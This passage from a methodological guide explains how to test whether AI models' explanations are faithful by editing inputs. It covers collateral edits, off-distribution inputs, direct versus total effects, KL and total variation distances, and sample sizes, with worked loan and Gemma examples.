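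Other edits change too much. GPT-4o had to remove a patient's temperature, blood pressure, pulse and breathing rate from one medical question, but it deleted the whole sentence, which also contained his body mass index. The edit was also arguably incomplete, because in a later sentence his blood pressure still "improves" to 101/70 after treatment, which implies that it had been worse.

An incomplete edit can make a true citation look false, and an edit that changes too much can make a false one look true. Matches that are too narrow or too broad mislead in the same way.

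Edits can also make a question incoherent. In one example, a patient's ultrasound showed a mass near the ovary, and the question asked which type of cell "this adnexal mass" came from. The edit deleted the ultrasound finding but left the question's reference to the mass. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to comment on the coherence of its own edits, but they did not use the comments because it rarely flagged a problem and sometimes flagged edits that were fine.

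Answer options cause a further problem when they identify people by the feature under test. Another of the social-bias questions describes a low-income man asking for help with measurements and a rich man checking an oven, then asks which of them is incompetent. The options include "the rich man" and "the low-income man". After a swap, the rich man asks for help and the low-income man checks the oven. A model that always chooses the person asking for help will now choose a different option, although wealth had no influence on its choice. The tester therefore has to compare answers by what the chosen man is doing, not by the wording of the option.

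Luo and colleagues found that their auxiliary model often confused which option referred to which person, so they rewrote the questions with neutral labels. For example, a question might introduce Person 1 and Person 2 and then say that Person 1 uses a wheelchair. The options use the same labels, so an edit can change who uses the wheelchair without changing the options. They report that this made their faithfulness measure more valid. Because the rewriting changes the original question, the tester should run the model again on the neutral version and use that result as the baseline for the edits.

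### Whether related features should stay fixed

Some features are related in the real world. A credit score partly reflects past payments, so an applicant who had never missed one would probably have a better score. A tester who removes the missed payments therefore has to decide whether to leave the low score unchanged.

For the original loan applicant, the result depends on the answer. Suppose a clean payment record would have raised the credit score from low to high. The applicant has no guarantor in any of these cases.

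| Version of the application | Missed payments | Credit score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Low | Reject |
| Payments edited, score fixed | No | Low | Reject |
| Payments edited, score changes with them | No | High | Approve |

Keeping the score fixed measures the *direct effect* of the missed payments, which excludes any effect they have through other features. It tests whether the model's decision depends on the payment record, given this credit score. Matton and colleagues chose direct effects because they expect an explanation to mention the features that influenced the answer directly, not those that influenced it only through other features.

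Letting the score change measures the *total effect* of the payment record, including its effect through the score. This shows whether the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had always paid on time, which is probably what the applicant wants to know. But the approval in the last row does not show that the bank's program uses the payment record, because a program that looked only at the credit score would also reject the original application and approve the edited one.

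The direct effect is therefore the better default for testing the sentence "The applicant has missed payments", but it has three drawbacks. First, a spotless payment record with a low credit score is an unusual combination, and the next section covers unnatural inputs. Second, a language model may infer missed payments from the low score even though the application no longer mentions them. Third, the low score can still mask the effect of the missed payments, as it did earlier. Testing for such backup causes also requires changing two features at once, but in that test the second change does not have to follow from the first.

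Even when related features are held constant, the edit has to change every mention of the cited feature. If the applicant's cover letter apologises for the missed payments, the apology has to be removed because it also mentions them. The credit score stays because it is a separate feature that the payments affect. An edit to the patient's gender also has to change the pronouns, because "he" is a mention of gender and not a consequence of it.

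### How often edits fail

Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each dataset and found faults in 6% of the social-bias sample and 10% of the medical sample. Because the samples are small, the 10% figure is compatible with a true error rate from about 3% to 22%.

Picture edits seem to fail more often, even after automatic checks. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test that removes one object from a picture. Automatic filters rejected an edit if it changed more than 20% of the picture, or if less than half of the changed area belonged to the target object. Only 35.5% of the candidate edits from one dataset and 41.1% from the other passed. The researchers then inspected 141 examples by hand and found that the edit and its description were correct in 87.9%. In a separate check, three annotators rated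 60 picture pairs. They judged that the edit had correctly removed the object in 93.3% of their ratings, and that the task still made sense in 86.1%.

In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding and colleagues require each edit to change more than 10% of the target area and less than 30% of the rest of the picture. These limits are loose for small objects: if the object covers 5% of the picture, an edit could pass while changing far more of the background than of the object. Failed edits get one retry, after which about a fifth of them pass and the researchers exclude the rest. This can skew the results towards features that are easy to edit, so a tester should report how many edits failed and for which features.

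An error rate of 10% may be tolerable in an average over many questions, but less so when the tester is labeling one sentence of one explanation, because that label may rest entirely on a faulty edit. Matton and colleagues manually checked the edits behind every individual question they discuss, and a tester who labels single sentences should do the same.

### A checklist for accepting an edit

The tester should go through this list before running the model on the edited input, since a tester who has seen the new output may be tempted to accept a flawed edit because its result is convenient. If any answer is no, the tester should repair the edit or mark the claim "not tested".

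1. Does the new value fit the claim? For "has missed payments", the replacement should be no missed payments, not fewer.
2. Is the new value plausible for this person or situation?
3. Does a word-by-word comparison with the original show only the intended changes?
4. Do all other mentions of the feature match the edit, including pronouns, paraphrases and later sentences?
5. If the edit removes the feature, is the old value now impossible to infer from the rest of the input?
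6. Do all other features have their original values, apart from any that the tester deliberately let change?
7. Does the question still make sense, without referring to anything the edit deleted?
8. Is it clear which person or thing each answer option refers to, before and after the edit?
9. Has someone other than the editor, human or machine, checked the result?

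## Edits that produce inputs unlike the training data

An edit that changes only the cited feature can still mislead, because the edited input may be *off-distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Common examples are forms with blank fields, sentences with missing words and pictures with grey patches. The model's answer may then reflect the strangeness of the input rather than the missing feature.

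### Errors in both directions

Suppose the bank adds a default to the loan stand-in for incomplete applications:

> If any field is blank, reject. Otherwise apply the rule.

A tester doesn't know about the default and checks two explanations by blanking the field each one cites. The first explanation is for the original applicant and cites the lack of a guarantor. The second is for an applicant with no missed payments, a high credit score, no guarantor and a long time in the job. The stand-in approves this second loan, and the explanation attributes the approval to the long time in the job, which the rule doesn't use.

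| Cited feature | Original decision | Field left blank | Field given the opposite value | Does the rule use the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant: no guarantor | Reject | Reject | Approve | Yes |
| Second applicant: long time in the job | Approve | Reject | Approve | No |

Blanking misleads the tester in both cases. The first applicant is still rejected because the default gives the same result as the rule, so a true citation looks false. The second applicant's approval becomes a rejection because blanking triggers the default, so a false citation looks true. Filling in the opposite value never triggers the default, and it correctly shows in both cases whether the citation is true.

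A language model has no written default, but its usual response to a gap can have the same effect.

### Lost information or a strange input

The best-known statement of the problem comes from work on image classifiers. Researchers used to check which pixels mattered by replacing the supposedly important ones and watching the classifier's accuracy fall. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the fall is ambiguous. Their argument has four steps:

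1. Machine learning assumes that a model will meet inputs like those it trained on.
2. Replacing part of an input with a fixed value produces inputs of a different kind.
3. A model may do badly on these inputs because it lacks the removed information, or because it never learned to treat the replacement value as meaning "nothing here".
4. The fall in accuracy doesn't show which of the two happened.

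"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" (Hooker et al., 2019) compared classifiers with and without retraining on edited pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The original classifier got 76.68% of unaltered pictures right, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of each picture's pixels were replaced with its average colour values. New classifiers trained from scratch on pictures altered this way got 63.53% right. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information a classifier needs, and most of the original fall in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

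Hooker and colleagues also use retraining as their remedy. It takes a lot of computation, since they trained five new models for every method and level of removal. They acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one whose behaviour they set out to explain. It may also learn to use a feature that the first model ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported that the method is persistently biased towards blurry maps of important pixels. A tester with one explanation and access to someone else's model can't retrain it, so Hooker and colleagues' argument is more useful here than their remedy.

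### What a strange input shows about one trained model

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with the objection. They say that if a researcher replaces some features and a single trained model's prediction changes, the replacement unambiguously caused the change. Training on such inputs might have led to a different prediction, but it would also have produced a different model.

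One of Hooker and colleagues' own experiments gives this reply some support. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, accuracy fell quickly unless they retrained the model. They took this as a failure of testing without retraining. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel the noise in the informative ones. If the fitted model did that, it did depend on the features they removed.

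Hase and colleagues argue that an explanation based on off-distribution inputs gives people a different kind of information from the kind they expect. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. People who read that a word was important expect to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence, which should depend on what it learned from data. On an off-distribution input, the model has no relevant data to draw on, so its response depends heavily on its *prior*, the tendencies built in by its design, and on its *random seed*, the number that sets its starting values and the order of its training examples.

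Their example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the researcher replaces it with MASK, a special marker that never occurs in the model's training data for this task. Each input has only one word, so every edited input is the same:

> importance of a word = *f*(word) − *f*(MASK)

A word's importance can be measured as the drop in the model's confidence in its original prediction when the word is replaced with MASK. Suppose two training runs produce models that both give "excellent" a 95% probability of being positive, but one gives MASK 90% and the other 20%. The importance of "excellent" is then 5 percentage points in the first model and 75 in the second. The difference comes entirely from the models' predictions for MASK, which the training data did not determine.

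This account of what goes wrong is better, but Hooker and colleagues' distinction still applies. The edit caused the change in output, but it both removed a word and inserted a strange marker, and an explanation that cites the word makes a claim only about the word. The input's strangeness can therefore be treated as another form of collateral change. A tester can look for it by removing the same feature in a more ordinary way and checking whether the output still changes.

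### Five ways to remove a word

Some ways of removing features make an input less like the training data than others do. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, on each of two tasks: comparing pairs of sentences and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, removed them in five different ways, and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unlike the training data each method made the input.

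| Method | What takes the place of a removed word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The word stays, but the rest of the model can't draw on it | One of the two best |
| MASK marker | A special marker | One of the two best |
| Slice out | Nothing, and the text closes up | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, sentiment) |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros in place of the numbers that represent the word | Up to 10.45 points below the MASK marker (BERT, sentiment) |
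| Marginalize | Likely words from another model, with the predictions averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best |

The last result is surprising because likely words should give the most natural text. One possible reason is that likely words add new evidence. If "terrible" fills the gap in "The film was ___", a classifier may reasonably change its answer. Low accuracy would then reflect the new word's meaning rather than unnatural text, so accuracy is an imperfect measure for this method.

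Hase and colleagues' remedy is *Counterfactual Training*, which adds to each training batch a copy of its examples with most words removed and the labels unchanged, so that the model learns to handle such inputs. This lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on the edited inputs by as much as 22.9 points. It also almost eliminated the differences between the methods of removal.

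In removal tests, the researchers searched for the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. The reductions were smaller in the specially trained models, by 24.16 points in one comparison. The researchers take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had made the ordinary models look easier to explain than they were. They don't claim that the special training removes all influence of the prior and the seed, and only someone who controls the model's training can use this method.

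### Large language models

Those experiments used small classifiers, each trained for one task, and the findings don't carry over unchanged to large language models. A large model has probably seen forms with gaps, misspelled messages and censored documents in training, so an incomplete input may be less unusual for it. But an outside tester rarely knows what was in the training data and can't be sure which inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

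Researchers still treat the problem as open. According to *Noiser* (2025), even a small change to a word or its numerical representation can make a text unlike the training data and destabilize the prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises the same concern about removing whole words and weakens their numerical representations instead. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that deletion results depend on how the words are deleted, so researchers should compare only results from identical edits.

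Such edits remain common despite these warnings. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words in questions with a filler symbol (padding) and blurs parts of pictures. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces influential words with blank space. These edits are easy to make and repeatable, which helps when comparing many methods, but they are weak evidence for whether a particular sentence of an explanation is true.

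Correcting the model's output instead of its input partly fixes this problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) adjusts a model's *logits*, the raw scores behind its probabilities, to offset the distortion that missing parts introduce. A simple linear correction was enough in its experiments. But many companies don't show users the logits of their language models, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

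The opposite error occurs when an answer stays the same after an edit because the model can draw on other information. This may matter more for large language models than it did for small classifiers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed source sentences that seemed to have shaped biographical text. The effect was limited regardless of the method used to pick the sentences, because a language model can write a plausible biography from what it learned in training.

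*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests that remove or mask inputs are unreliable for large language models, partly for this reason. The paper acknowledges that an unchanged answer can also count against an explanation, since the model evidently didn't need the cited feature. Both readings can fit the same result. Suppose a model names the capital of a country and cites a passage in the prompt, then gives the same answer after the tester deletes the passage. The model may have ignored the passage all along, or it may have used the passage at first and relied on memory after the deletion.

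A model may also correct an error that an edit introduces. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) raises this possibility about an earlier test that inserted errors such as "2 + 3 = 6" into a model's written reasoning. If the model treats the error as a typo and corrects for it, its answer will stay the same even if it relies on that line.

### The case for unnatural inputs

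Some researchers argue that a test should use inputs that never occur naturally, because natural data can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base this on a distinction between things in the world and the values a program receives. Changing one field of a form doesn't change the others, even if the things they describe are closely related. They argue that one has to vary the fields independently to learn what the program does with each.

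They illustrate the point with two features, *X₁* and *X₂*, which are each 0 or 1 and always equal in the data. The program outputs *X₁* and ignores *X₂*. They measure the credit due to a feature by its *Shapley value*, the average change in the expected output when the feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. For an input where both features are 1, there are two ways to calculate the credit for *X₂*:

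- **Keeping the natural connection.** With nothing known, the expected output is ½. Learning first that *X₂* is 1 reveals that *X₁* is also 1, so the expected output rises by ½. Learning *X₂* after *X₁* adds nothing. The credit for *X₂* is (½ + 0) ÷ 2 = ¼.
- **Breaking the connection.** Learning *X₂* says nothing about *X₁*, so the expected output doesn't move in either order. The credit for *X₂* is 0.

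Only the second result describes the program correctly. Computing it requires running the program on combinations such as *X₁* = 1 and *X₂* = 0, which never occur in the data, and critics object to evaluating a model on such "impossible data points".

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether an explanation method should break or keep the correlations between features depends on what the explanation is for. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features both ways. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell far more with the ranking that broke the correlations. The other ranking gave credit to features that the model hardly used, and changing those did little to lower an applicant's predicted risk.

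In a second case, the researchers wanted to find which of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug. The 40 true causes were known, and the model used only some of the genes in correlated groups. The ranking that preserved the correlations between genes found more of the true causes. It spread credit to genes the model did not use, which helped because the researchers wanted to learn about the biology rather than one particular model.

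*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent, and otherwise define the "absence" of a feature differently.

For the sentence "The applicant has no guarantor", Janzing and colleagues' argument is stronger, because the sentence is about the bank's program and not about borrowers in general. However, their experiments and Chen and colleagues' used linear models, in which changing a feature by a given amount has the same effect on every input, so testing on an impossible applicant doesn't distort the result. A language model may treat an impossible applicant quite differently from an ordinary one, so an effect found on an impossible applicant may not hold for an ordinary one.

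The argument justifies only some unnatural inputs. A tester can separate two features by using unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a clean payment record with a low credit score, without using blank fields or MASK markers.

### Three remedies and their costs

Matton and colleagues used an auxiliary model to rewrite text fluently because they wanted more realistic edits than deleting or randomly replacing words would give. Such rewrites still need the checks in the previous section, and text from a language model may itself influence the model being tested. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that artificial inputs can contain patterns that a model responds to, and gives the example that some models prefer text they wrote themselves.

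Another remedy is to average the model's answers over many likely replacements. This takes many more runs, and Hase and colleagues found that it required too much computation to include in their training. Any average can hide an edit that reverses the decision, and favouring likely values makes this worse. Suppose that only one in 20 applicants with missed payments and a low credit score has a guarantor. Likely replacements will then leave "no guarantor" unchanged 19 times out of 20, and the stand-in will approve only 5% of the edited applications. The lack of a guarantor will seem to have little influence, although naming one reverses the decision every time.

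Madsen and colleagues leave the gap visible and tell the model about it. Their test of sentiment explanations works as follows:

1. Ask the model to classify a film review. The instructions say that the text may contain words replaced by "[REDACTED]", and they allow the answers "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown".
2. Ask the model to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
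3. Replace those words in the review with "[REDACTED]".
4. Start a new session, so that the earlier conversation can't influence the answer, and classify the edited review with the same instructions.
5. Count the explanation as faithful if the model can no longer classify the review.

The option "unknown" is useful because it lets the model answer without guessing. An earlier study had trouble because ChatGPT tended not to choose between positive and negative when information was missing. Madsen and colleagues' test counts such non-answers as a result.

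They also checked whether the instructions alone changed the task. Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested, was about as accurate with the sentence about redaction as without it. Faithfulness varied more. The same model's lists of important words passed consistently on only two of four tasks, while the much smaller Mistral 7B did best on film reviews. The models date from 2023, so the test's design is of more lasting interest than the scores.

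One of Madsen and colleagues' checks is less convincing. In a variant of the test, they have the model redact the text itself, assuming that text written by the model is not off-distribution. The two variants gave similar results, so they conclude that the marker causes no problem. But both variants put the same marker into the text, so both could be distorted in the same way. They also acknowledge that nobody can fully verify that a model understands the instructions as intended.

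Most explanations don't imply that the model would answer "unknown" if the cited feature were redacted. A model does predict that answer when it lists words without which the sentiment "can not be determined". But the explanation "The applicant has no guarantor" doesn't imply it, because a lender may well decide without that information. If redacting the guarantor field changes "reject" to "unknown", the model treats the field as relevant, but the tester still doesn't know whether a guarantor would have secured the loan. The model may also answer "unknown" whenever it sees a redaction, which the tester can check by redacting some other field as a control.

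*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) later compared two measures of faithfulness. One averages three tests, including one that removes key words and checks whether the model identifies the remaining text as insufficient. The other adapts Madsen and colleagues' approach, but edits the explanation instead of the input. The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. The first measure counted only the top quarter of scores as faithful, so the cutoff itself caused some of the disagreement, and two unrelated measures could easily disagree that often. Passing one measure therefore gives little reason to expect a pass on the other.

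### When a more natural edit changes too much

Making an edit more natural can reintroduce collateral change. The original loan explanation falsely cited the applicant's short time in the job. Suppose a tester asks an auxiliary model to lengthen that time and make the whole application believable. People with steady jobs tend to have better financial records, so the auxiliary model improves the applicant's financial record too.

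| Version of the application | Time in the job | Missed payments | Credit score | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short | Yes | Low | No | Reject |
| Only the job changed | Long | Yes | Low | No | Reject |
| Believable rewrite | Long | No | High | No | Approve |

The believable rewrite makes the false citation look true. Time in the job gets credit, like *X₂* in Janzing and colleagues' example, because features that the program does use changed with it. A checker who asks only whether the text reads naturally may prefer the third version to the second.

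To test this claim, the tester should use natural wording but keep the other features fixed, even if the resulting applicant is unusual. It is better to redact a feature only when it has no suitable replacement value. When two kinds of edit are possible, running both is an easy check. If a blank field changes the decision and an ordinary replacement doesn't, the tester should suspect that the blank itself caused the change.

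Sometimes an edit contradicts another part of the input. If the applicant is 20 years old, "15 years in the present job" may lead the model to treat the whole application as unreliable. A shorter period, such as three years, may avoid this. Otherwise the tester can write two new applications in which the applicant is 45, one with a short time in the job and one with a long time, and compare the model's answers. Because the age is the same in both, it can't explain a difference between the answers. However, the result applies to a 45-year-old applicant, and the tester has to assume that the model would treat the 20-year-old in the same way.

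## Measuring the change in output and setting the label

Comparing outputs is easy with the loan stand-in, because it has only two answers and always gives the same one for the same application. But a language model may reject an application on one run and approve it on the next. It may also refuse to decide, or give a long answer in which the decision is hard to find. Before seeing any results, the tester should therefore choose what to compare, how many runs to collect and how big a change counts.

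### What to compare

The simplest measure is a *flipped answer*, where the edit changes the model's output from "reject" to "approve". This works for a program that always returns the same output for the same input. A tester can make most language models nearly that predictable by setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. But this measure misses any change in probability that leaves the answer the same. Suppose a model answers with one word, "reject" or "approve", and an edit lowers the probability of "reject" from 95% to 55%. At temperature zero the model still answers "reject", so the tester misses a large influence. An edit that lowers the probability from 51% to 49% flips the answer, even though its influence is much smaller.

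The tester can avoid this by comparing the *answer probabilities* directly, if the provider reveals them. Many providers don't, and Matton and colleagues designed their method for models that return only text. Probabilities are also less informative when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning often determines the answer. The probability of "reject" is then close to 0% or 100% for that line of reasoning.

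The third measure is the *rate of a behaviour* over repeated runs, such as the share of 30 responses that reject the loan. This is the best choice for most language models. It takes more computation, but it needs only the model's text output, works for models that reason before answering, and can measure any behaviour that a yes/no question can identify, not only fixed answers.

The tester must also decide how to handle responses that don't give one of the expected answers. In the nursing example, Matton and colleagues discarded any response that chose neither candidate and kept sampling until they had 100 clear choices. That was reasonable for comparing two candidates, but it would hide an edit that makes the model stop refusing. Counting refusals as a separate answer is safer. Matton and colleagues also found that a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) often cut off Claude 3.5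 Sonnet mid-sentence, so they doubled it. If an edit makes the reasoning longer, a tight limit could remove answers from the edited version but not the original.

### Why one run before and one after is not enough

The nursing example shows how misleading a single pair of runs can be. GPT-3.5 chose the older candidate 26% of the time and the younger one 74% of the time. If a tester ran that same question twice without editing anything, the two answers would differ with probability

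> 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.38

After the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose the older candidate 70% of the time, which is a large effect. Yet one run of each version would still give the same candidate with probability

> (0.26 × 0.70) + (0.74 × 0.30) = 0.40

A tester who runs each version once would therefore see a flip 38% of the time if the edit did nothing and 60% of the time with this large effect, so a single flip is weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

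### When the model reasons before it answers

Matton and colleagues asked each model to give its explanation before its answer, so the model wrote a new explanation as well as a new answer for each edited question. An edit can therefore affect the answer both directly and by changing the reasoning that leads up to it. Rerunning the model measures the *total effect* of the edit, which combines the two.

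This is consistent with the earlier advice to measure direct effects, which keeps the other input features fixed but lets the model's reasoning change. When a tester names a guarantor and leaves the credit score alone, the result includes any influence through what the model writes about the guarantor, but none through the credit score.

A tester could try to isolate the direct effect by pasting the old reasoning under the edited application. But the application would now include a guarantor, contradicting the old reasoning that nobody has guaranteed the loan, and the model's response to this contradiction would be hard to interpret. The explanation "because the applicant has no guarantor" also usually refers to the total effect, since it doesn't matter to the applicant whether the guarantor changes the decision through the written reasoning or independently of it.

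### The label belongs to the original sentence

The rerun tests only the original explanation, even though it also produces a new one. Suppose the original explanation said the applicant had no guarantor, and the model approves the edited application, explaining that "the applicant has a guarantor and a steady income". The new answer is evidence about the original sentence. Checking the new explanation would take separate edits, because its claims are about a different application.

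The insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues edits the input first, then checks whether the model's new explanation mentions the inserted word. Matton and colleagues object that the result may not reflect how faithful the model is on the original question. The objection doesn't invalidate the test, but its label describes the explanation of the edited input.

With repeated sampling, the sentence citing the feature comes from one response, but the rate before the edit comes from all the responses to the original input, including those that gave other reasons. The label therefore describes how the model generally treats this input, and it can't show that the feature mattered in the one run that produced the sentence.

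### Distances between answer distributions

When there are more than two possible answers, a single rate may miss part of the change. The causal concept effect of Matton and colleagues was introduced earlier as an average of distances *D*, one for each replacement value. For *D* they use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

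> *D* = sum over all answers *y* of *P*(*y* after the edit) × ln [ *P*(*y* after the edit) ÷ *P*(*y* before the edit) ]

For the gender swap in the nursing example, this gives

> 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) = 0.42

The value is zero if the edit doesn't change the distribution, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping "before" and "after" gives 0.41 for the same numbers, and the difference between the two orders can be much larger.

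The divergence gives extra weight to answers that were rare before the edit. If an edit raises the approval rate from 1% to 11%, *D* is 0.17, but if it raises the rate from 45% to 55%, *D* is 0.02. If the model never approved the loan before the edit but sometimes does afterwards, *D* is infinite. Counts of zero are common with 30 or 50 responses, so the formula can't be applied directly to raw counts.

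Luo and colleagues replaced the divergence with the *total variation distance*:

> *D* = ½ × sum over all answers *y* of | *P*(*y* after the edit) − *P*(*y* before the edit) |

This measure always lies between 0 and 1. With two possible answers, it is the difference between the two rates, which is 0.44 for the gender swap. Luo and colleagues chose it because it is simpler and puts a concept's effect on the same scale as the rate at which explanations credit that concept. It is also easier to explain to someone who has to act on the label.

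Neither distance shows the direction of the change, so testing a claim that something "counted against" the applicant requires the signed change in the approval rate. Chance also pushes both distances above zero. If a model approves half of all runs regardless of the edit, the approval rates in two batches of 30 responses will still differ by about 10 percentage points on average.

### Pooling related concepts to save samples

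Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of each question, a total of 14,900 responses per model for the social-bias questions and 17,200 for the medical ones. Estimates from 50 responses are still noisy, so they used a three-part *Bayesian hierarchical model* to share information between related concepts.

1. For each edit, a regression describes how the odds of each answer change. Let *I* be 0 for the original question and 1 for the edited one. The logarithm of the odds of an answer, relative to a chosen baseline answer, is *α* + *β* × *I*. The number *β* is the effect of the edit.
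2. Every concept belongs to a category. For the social-bias questions, there were three: who the people are, what they do, and the situation they are in.
3. All the *β* values in a category share one assumption, which is that they scatter around zero with a spread *σ*. The data from the whole set of questions determine *σ*.

If edits to people's identities changed the answers to many questions, *σ* for that category will be large, and the method will adjust a moderate shift in one more question very little. If edits to the situation almost never changed an answer, *σ* will be small, and the method will treat a shift of the same size mostly as noise and pull the estimate towards zero. Related concepts have effects of similar size, but the direction can vary, so the scatter is centred on zero. Gender, for example, could make an answer more likely in one question and less likely in the next.

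This helps only if the categories have enough members. The auxiliary model first sorted the social-bias concepts into 40 categories, which the researchers merged into the three above. The estimates also don't reach exactly zero. In the bake sale question, swapping the men's wealth didn't change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but all three concepts in the question still got an effect of 0.03, so a value of that size probably means that no effect was detected.

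Pooling is better suited to surveying many questions than to labeling one sentence of an explanation. If a feature matters in one case but rarely elsewhere, pooling will shrink its estimated effect, and the label will depend partly on how the model answered other people's questions. Luo and colleagues, who ran open models themselves and could collect more responses, left out the hierarchical model and calculated the distances directly from the counts. A tester with one explanation should also calculate the distances this way.

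### A worked case with counts

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) is an automated system that finds odd behaviour in language models and tests what caused it by editing the prompt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a short animation program. The program contains a function that takes two numbers, "max" and "min", and returns a random whole number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9.

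A second model, acting as investigator, proposed the explanation that the parameter names had misled Gemma. The measurement would be the same for a sentence in Gemma's own explanation.

1. The system collected 30 responses to the original prompt.
2. It fixed one yes/no question for the whole investigation, which asks, in short, whether the response treats "max" as the top of the range.
3. A separate language model answered that question for each response.
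4. The investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", left the rest of the code alone, and collected another 30 responses with the same settings.
5. The separate model answered the same question for the new batch.

Settling the question before reading the new responses is a useful precaution, because someone who has already read them can easily adjust the definition of the error until the edit seems to have worked.

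Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the neutral names. The rates are 86.7% and 3.3%, so the edit lowered the error rate by 83 percentage points. The *standard error*, which shows how much such a difference typically varies from one pair of batches to the next, is

> √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n* ] = √[ (0.867 × 0.133) ÷ 30 + (0.033 × 0.967) ÷ 30 ] = 0.07

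The standard error is 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 70 to 97 points. The formula is crude when a rate is so close to zero. Newcombe's method handles such rates better and still gives 62 to 92 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

### Cut-offs and filters

Karvonen and colleagues turned their experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more in either direction, counted it as false if the change was 15 points or less, and left out everything in between. The gap makes it unlikely that noise alone will switch a claim's label between true and false.

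They acknowledge a side effect of the upper cut-off. If a behaviour occurs in only 30% of responses, an edit that eliminates it lowers the rate by just 30 points, so the explanation can't be labelled true. Similarly, a tester using the 50-point rule could not confirm a correct explanation of a rejection that happens in two runs out of five, unless the edit made rejections more common.

Three filters removed claims that the counts alone would have let through:

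- **Coherence.** A language model scored how concrete the proposed cause was on a scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers kept claims that scored at least 3. This excludes cases such as a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial rewording.
- **Reproducibility.** An agent carried out the edit again from its description, perhaps in other words, and about 90% of the claims held up.
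- **Confounds.** A language model that didn't know the outcome compared the two prompts and flagged edits that changed more than one thing. About 90% of the claims passed.

For Gemma, the researchers started with 4,433 claims and ended with 1,294 after filtering them and balancing the numbers of true and false claims. They could discard cases because they were building a dataset. A tester checking a particular sentence has to report something even when the result falls between 15 and 50 points.

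The reproducibility check is the most useful one to adopt. If "a guarantor has signed for this loan" reverses the decision but "the applicant's brother guarantees the loan" doesn't, the reversal may depend on the first sentence's wording.

### How many responses a "no effect" label needs

The parameter names gave a clear result partly because both rates were near the ends of the scale. The standard error is largest when both are near one half:

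| Responses per version | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval around a measured change of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points | −44 to 44 |
| 30 | 13 points | −25 to 25 |
| 100 | 7 points | −14 to 14 |
| 400 | 3.5 points | −7 to 7 |

With 30 responses per version, a tester who measures no change at all can't rule out a true change of 20 points. With 10 responses, even 40 points is possible.

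The 15-point cut-off is less reliable than it looks when rates are near one half. An edit that has no effect will appear to change the rate by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time with 30 responses, and about half the time with 10. Missing a real effect matters more for explanations, because it could lead someone to call a true citation false. If an edit really moves the rate from 65% to 35%, a test with 30 responses will show a change of 15 points or less about one time in nine, and a test with 10 responses will do so more than one time in five.

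Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per claim to evaluate models and 10 for most of the claims they used in training. Using fewer in training is sensible because a model that learns from tens of thousands of labels can tolerate some wrong ones, but for a single applicant, a wrong label isn't averaged out over many others.

Rates near 0% or 100% need fewer responses. If the model rejects the loan in all 30 responses before the edit and all 30 after it, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. Newcombe's method puts the limits at about 11 points either way, which is tight enough for many purposes. At rates near one half, getting the limits within 15 points takes about 90 responses per version, assuming the measured change is exactly zero.

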